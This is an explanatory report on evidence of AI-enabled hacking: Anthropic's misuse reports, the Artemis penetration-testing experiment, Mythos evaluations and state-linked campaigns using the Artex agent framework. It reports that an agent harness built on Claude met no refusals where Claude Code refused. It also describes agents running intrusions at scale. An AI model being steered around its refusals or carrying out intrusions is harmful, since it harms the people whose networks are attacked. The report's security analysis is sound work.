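Anthropic answered some of the objections in its next major account of hacking, though that account mostly covered new cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, included indicators of compromise for several operations, such as internet addresses the attackers had used. Outsiders could now search their own records for some of these attackers, as Beaumont had wanted. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts had largely applauded the account.

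The attribution was also easier to check in at least one case, because Microsoft had separately reached much the same conclusion. Anthropic linked a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so that they could redirect guests to malicious servers. As Martin noted, Microsoft had already published its own investigation of this technique in July and tied it to part of the same group.

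Anthropic again agreed with its critics about common tools. The report says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that the change was in the cost of labour. For instance, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work when they stole more than 2,100 sets of cloud access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

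By then, human preparation had become less of an obstacle. Anyone could download a framework such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of what the 2025 hackers had to build themselves. Another group, Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, had agents that kept looking for software flaws while the group was away. This is a clearer example of autonomy than the 2025 campaign, which ran during office hours.

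Anthropic was also more careful about what autonomy means. It called autonomy and harm "separate axes" and said that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Critics had made a similar point about the automation share in 2025. A reader who knew only the 80% to 90% figure could easily have assumed that more automation meant more damage.

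Anthropic still chose which cases to publish, and it said that they were not typical. Martin pointed out that it gave no overall figures for how much misuse it had found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an analysis of real-world misuse that Anthropic partly shared through Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Anthropic's own investigators supplied that analysis, so its appearance in Verizon's report doesn't make it independent evidence. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies would stop publishing such cases unless governments and others rewarded or required it.

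The September report adds almost nothing about the 2025 campaign itself. It gives no indicators, victims or further grounds for blaming China, and it calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", whereas the 2025 report named a Chinese state-sponsored group. It also warns investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. Two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates, yet the group collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence. This weakens one of Klein's reasons for attributing the 2025 campaign to the Chinese state, since choosing targets that would suit a ministry doesn't prove that the ministry was in charge. The later cases make the 2025 account easier to believe, because other hackers used AI agents in much the same way. But no victim, government or security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the 2025 campaign.

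## Evidence from outside the companies' misuse reports

The 2025 Claude campaign isn't the only evidence on whether AI can do real hacking and whether states use it at scale. One way to test AI's hacking ability is to have an agent try to hack a network, with the owner's permission, and compare its results with people's. The Journal's December 2025 story, which reached the front page on the 12th, covered such an experiment.

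### An experiment on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten penetration testers $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They gave each tester an ordinary student account and asked for at least ten hours of work. They set several AI agents the same task, including their own, Artemis, in which a supervising model plans the work and assigns tasks to helper agents, up to eight at a time in this test. A separate component checks the findings.

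Each real flaw earned points for technical difficulty, plus one to eight points for severity. Artemis came second with 95.2 points, behind one human tester with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. Nine of its 11 reports were real flaws and two (about 18%) were false, while eight of the humans made no false reports. Artemis ranked second partly because the scoring favoured difficult flaws. By number of real flaws alone, it would have come third, behind two testers who found 13 each.

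Some of Artemis's mistakes resemble Claude's in the 2025 campaign. It reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the site had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten human testers found in a program that used one. But it got into an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers refused to load the page.

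Claude Code refused the task, but Artemis met no refusals, even though its better version used the same Claude model for much of the work. The researchers concluded that the software and instructions around a model can determine whether it refuses. Dan Tentler had doubted that the 2025 hackers got as much out of Claude as Anthropic said, but this finding makes Anthropic's account more plausible.

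The version of Artemis that came second cost $59 an hour to run, or $472 for an eight-hour day. The Journal compared this with the $2,000 to $2,500 a day that a human tester charges, which makes Artemis's cost roughly a fifth to a quarter of a tester's fee. But $59 is almost as much as a salaried tester earns, which Lin and colleagues put at about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour. It also excludes the cost of the researcher who watched the agent the whole time. Another version cost $18 an hour and beat five of the testers, but 45% of its reports were false.

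The Artemis experiment established that an AI agent could do much of a professional's work on a real network, using models that are now well out of date. It can't show how well Artemis would do as a spy, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A spy would have to get past those blocks and might then need to stay hidden for months. The network also wasn't especially hard to get into, since every human tester found at least one critical flaw. OpenAI supported the research with an unrestricted gift, but the researchers published Artemis, so anyone who doubts the result can try it.

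### Mythos and the search for flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave only selected organisations access, so they could secure their own software first. McMillan and Chip Cutter, who covered Mythos for the Journal that month, cautioned that most attacks don't need zero-days. Lin and colleagues had written much the same in their paper, saying that most real break-ins involve stolen passwords, badly configured systems, phishing, or flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. A model that finds thousands of unknown flaws could therefore matter a great deal to software makers and still change little about how most spies break in.

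Much of the early evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic, which also decided who could use it. The most thorough outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. An attacker who has spotted a weakness in a program still has to work out how to use it.

Epoch combined about 15 tests of how well models exploit flaws and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release, but Epoch found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored close to the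 maximum.

It was much less clear that Mythos was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much more. The extra searching could explain the increase even if Mythos was no better than the previous model.

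The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that many other programs rely on, had reportedly already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage in this area was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which would still save people a lot of checking.

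The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The testers couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system, though, according to Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit. The Artemis experiment hadn't answered that question either.

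People who used these models disagreed about how much skill they still required. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) emphasised that people were needed to direct the models and check the results. But an unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos could find more than its predecessors with less detailed instructions, which lowers the barrier for beginners. State hackers would gain less from this than amateurs. Finding out whether states are using the models this way requires looking at real attacks, since these tests show only what a model can do.

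### What investigators saw in October 2026

McMillan's October 2026 story in The Wall Street Journal relied mostly on firms that respond to break-ins. These firms work on the victims' networks, where they can see what an AI company usually can't. Experts were calling the month "Black October" because of a surge in attacks that used AI, and investigators told McMillan that they could no longer keep up. The Russian state-owned site InoSMI republished the story in translation on 25 October.

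The story's evidence about state hackers is brief. Steven Adair and his colleagues at Volexity said that state hackers from China and Russia were using AI tools, as were criminals. Adair had also been an outside source for the Journal's Claude story. Volexity investigates break-ins itself, so their account is stronger evidence than a general opinion. But McMillan described no particular state attack, and his detailed examples involve criminals or unidentified hackers. In one, a startup founder woke up to $449 in charges for AI services he hadn't used.

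The story's best evidence is about how quickly AI spread among hackers in general. Sherri Davidoff, founder of the consultancy LMG Security, surveys investigators every three months about what they find in real attacks. Almost none had noticed signs of AI a year earlier, but in the latest quarter such signs were common. Some of that increase may have come from investigators learning what to look for. This is less of a problem with the evidence from Sophos, another security firm, which gained access to the systems of Aurora, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, and traced a year of its work. Aurora first used AI to build its tools and infrastructure, and by the end was using it inside victims' networks to look for ways into other accounts.

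Aurora also switched from models such as Anthropic's to open ones such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic would have been unable to see the group's activity after that, but Sophos could still follow it. If other hackers are making the same switch, American AI companies' disclosures will cover a shrinking share of hackers' AI use.

"Black October" was a loose label. Some of the month's incidents resulted from human error, as Lake (2026) explained in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. Researchers had used AI to find the month's two most alarming software flaws, which were in the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Attackers then raced to exploit the flaws before website owners could fix them. AI helped create that danger, but it is different from a state using AI to break into a ministry.

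### Artex

McMillan's story also mentioned Artex, a Chinese hacking program unrelated to Stanford's Artemis, which has provided much better evidence of state use. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testers, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). The user gives it a target and a goal, and AI agents plan the steps and run ordinary hacking tools. The developer withdrew the public code on 8 October, after people had made more than 12,000 copies.

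Because so many copies of Artex are in circulation, finding it in an attack doesn't show that China or any other state was responsible. For instance, hackers used it to steal data on about 68,000 people from South Korean banks, and CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) does not attribute the case it covers to any state.

In October, Microsoft linked a Chinese state-backed group, Storm-0940, to an attack using Artex on the software company ConnectWise and its customers. Arghire (2026) reports in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* that the hackers targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access at some of them. The security firm Wiz then found overlapping activity aimed at other software companies. Wiz examined some of the targets itself, so its findings support Microsoft's account, but it used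 Microsoft's name for the group and so didn't independently establish who was behind the activity.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026), published on 25 November, named six groups that had used the program, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Microsoft's earlier *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) had described another of the six, Storm-3358, as financially motivated, so the list isn't limited to government spies. Microsoft wrote that the groups used Artex to "accelerate their existing workflows". It had said much the same about chatbots in February 2024, but now an agent was carrying out parts of the attack.

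CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) is the most detailed account of a single campaign. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese state-backed group it has followed since 2021. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence and nuclear power. The agents ran on DeepSeek and on a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

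CrowdStrike confirmed later-stage activity at nine of the organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). At those nine, the hackers had broken in and continued working. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), for CyberScoop, reports that CrowdStrike said about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed as compromised or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in. CyberScoop's headline omitted that distinction and described all 140 as compromised. Both numbers could be right, since hackers can break in without doing anything further, but nine is the safer measure of harm.

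Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that hackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, and that with Artex the number could exceed 1,500. Like the 80% to 90% figure for Claude, this measures only activity, and a human operator steered the agents. Even so, nine serious intrusions among more than 200 targets in 11 days is a lot for a team that CrowdStrike thought could be small.

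Outsiders have more reason to believe CrowdStrike's account than Anthropic's in 2025. The hackers' server occasionally exposed its files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of what the agents had done, so it had evidence from the attackers' side as well as from victims. But CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and no victim or government had been cited as confirming its findings when Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) appeared on 3 November.

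Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that Kaspersky also described Chinese-linked hackers using AI attack platforms. Kaspersky is a Russian company with little reason to help an American one blame China. Microsoft's findings can't confirm CrowdStrike's because the Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 campaigns were separate. But together the reports make a strong case that Chinese state-backed hackers were using AI agents on a large scale by October 2026.

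### The breaches at US agencies

The New York Times report of 4 December added evidence from the victims' government. One of its three reporters was Dustin Volz, McMillan's co-author on the January 2025 Gemini story (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Officials told the Times they were quite confident that hackers linked to China had broken into a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Officials and outside experts said only that such hackers were likely responsible for the breaches of the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use.

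The system the CIA used was unclassified and meant for analysing publicly available information. AsiaOne called the networks sensitive, which may well be true, but the word could easily suggest that the hackers had reached the agency's secrets. The Times said it wasn't clear how significant the breaches were. Officials thought AI had most likely allowed the hackers to carry out several break-ins in quick succession, so the claimed benefit here too was speed.

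The report still adds something the Claude story lacked, because US officials can draw on evidence from the breached networks and don't sell an AI model. The Times also had research from SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. But readers can't inspect any of this, and officials' confidence can't replace published evidence. It would be reasonable to treat the link to China as probable and the damage as unknown.

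### Do established defences still work?

Meyers said of agent attacks in general, "It's not hopeless, but you've got to take action." *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed and, according to Microsoft, introduces no new attack techniques. If so, an organisation that installs security updates promptly should block many of its attempts. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda used digital keys that the victim hadn't changed since 2022. Replacing old keys, which is routine advice, would have closed that route to a person or an AI.

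John Hultquist of Google had pointed out before Artex existed that speed also has a drawback for spies. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that builds offensive hacking tools, said that hackers who use Artex to move very fast give up stealth and depth.

Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, gathered similar views from security experts in September. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued that companies can monitor what AI agents do, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. He and the others were mostly discussing AI companies' own agents that had got out of control. Only part of the argument applies to state-backed hackers, because a company can't restrict a Chinese spy's agent the way it can restrict its own. Monitoring and limited permissions also help against intruders.

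Acting in time is the harder problem for defenders. On 21 October, CISA said it hadn't yet seen anyone exploit the month's website flaws. Five days later it listed them as under attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. The National Security Agency and the FBI advised companies that couldn't install the fix immediately to switch off their websites, McMillan reported, and several governments switched off their own. Switching off a website works as a defence, but few organisations could do it often.

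Defenders also have to deal with more attackers. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) described two groups that broke into many organisations using only simple software to connect a model to their tools. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but hadn't sped up defence. He thought this might be temporary, since AI could eventually install security updates automatically without interrupting a website's normal work.
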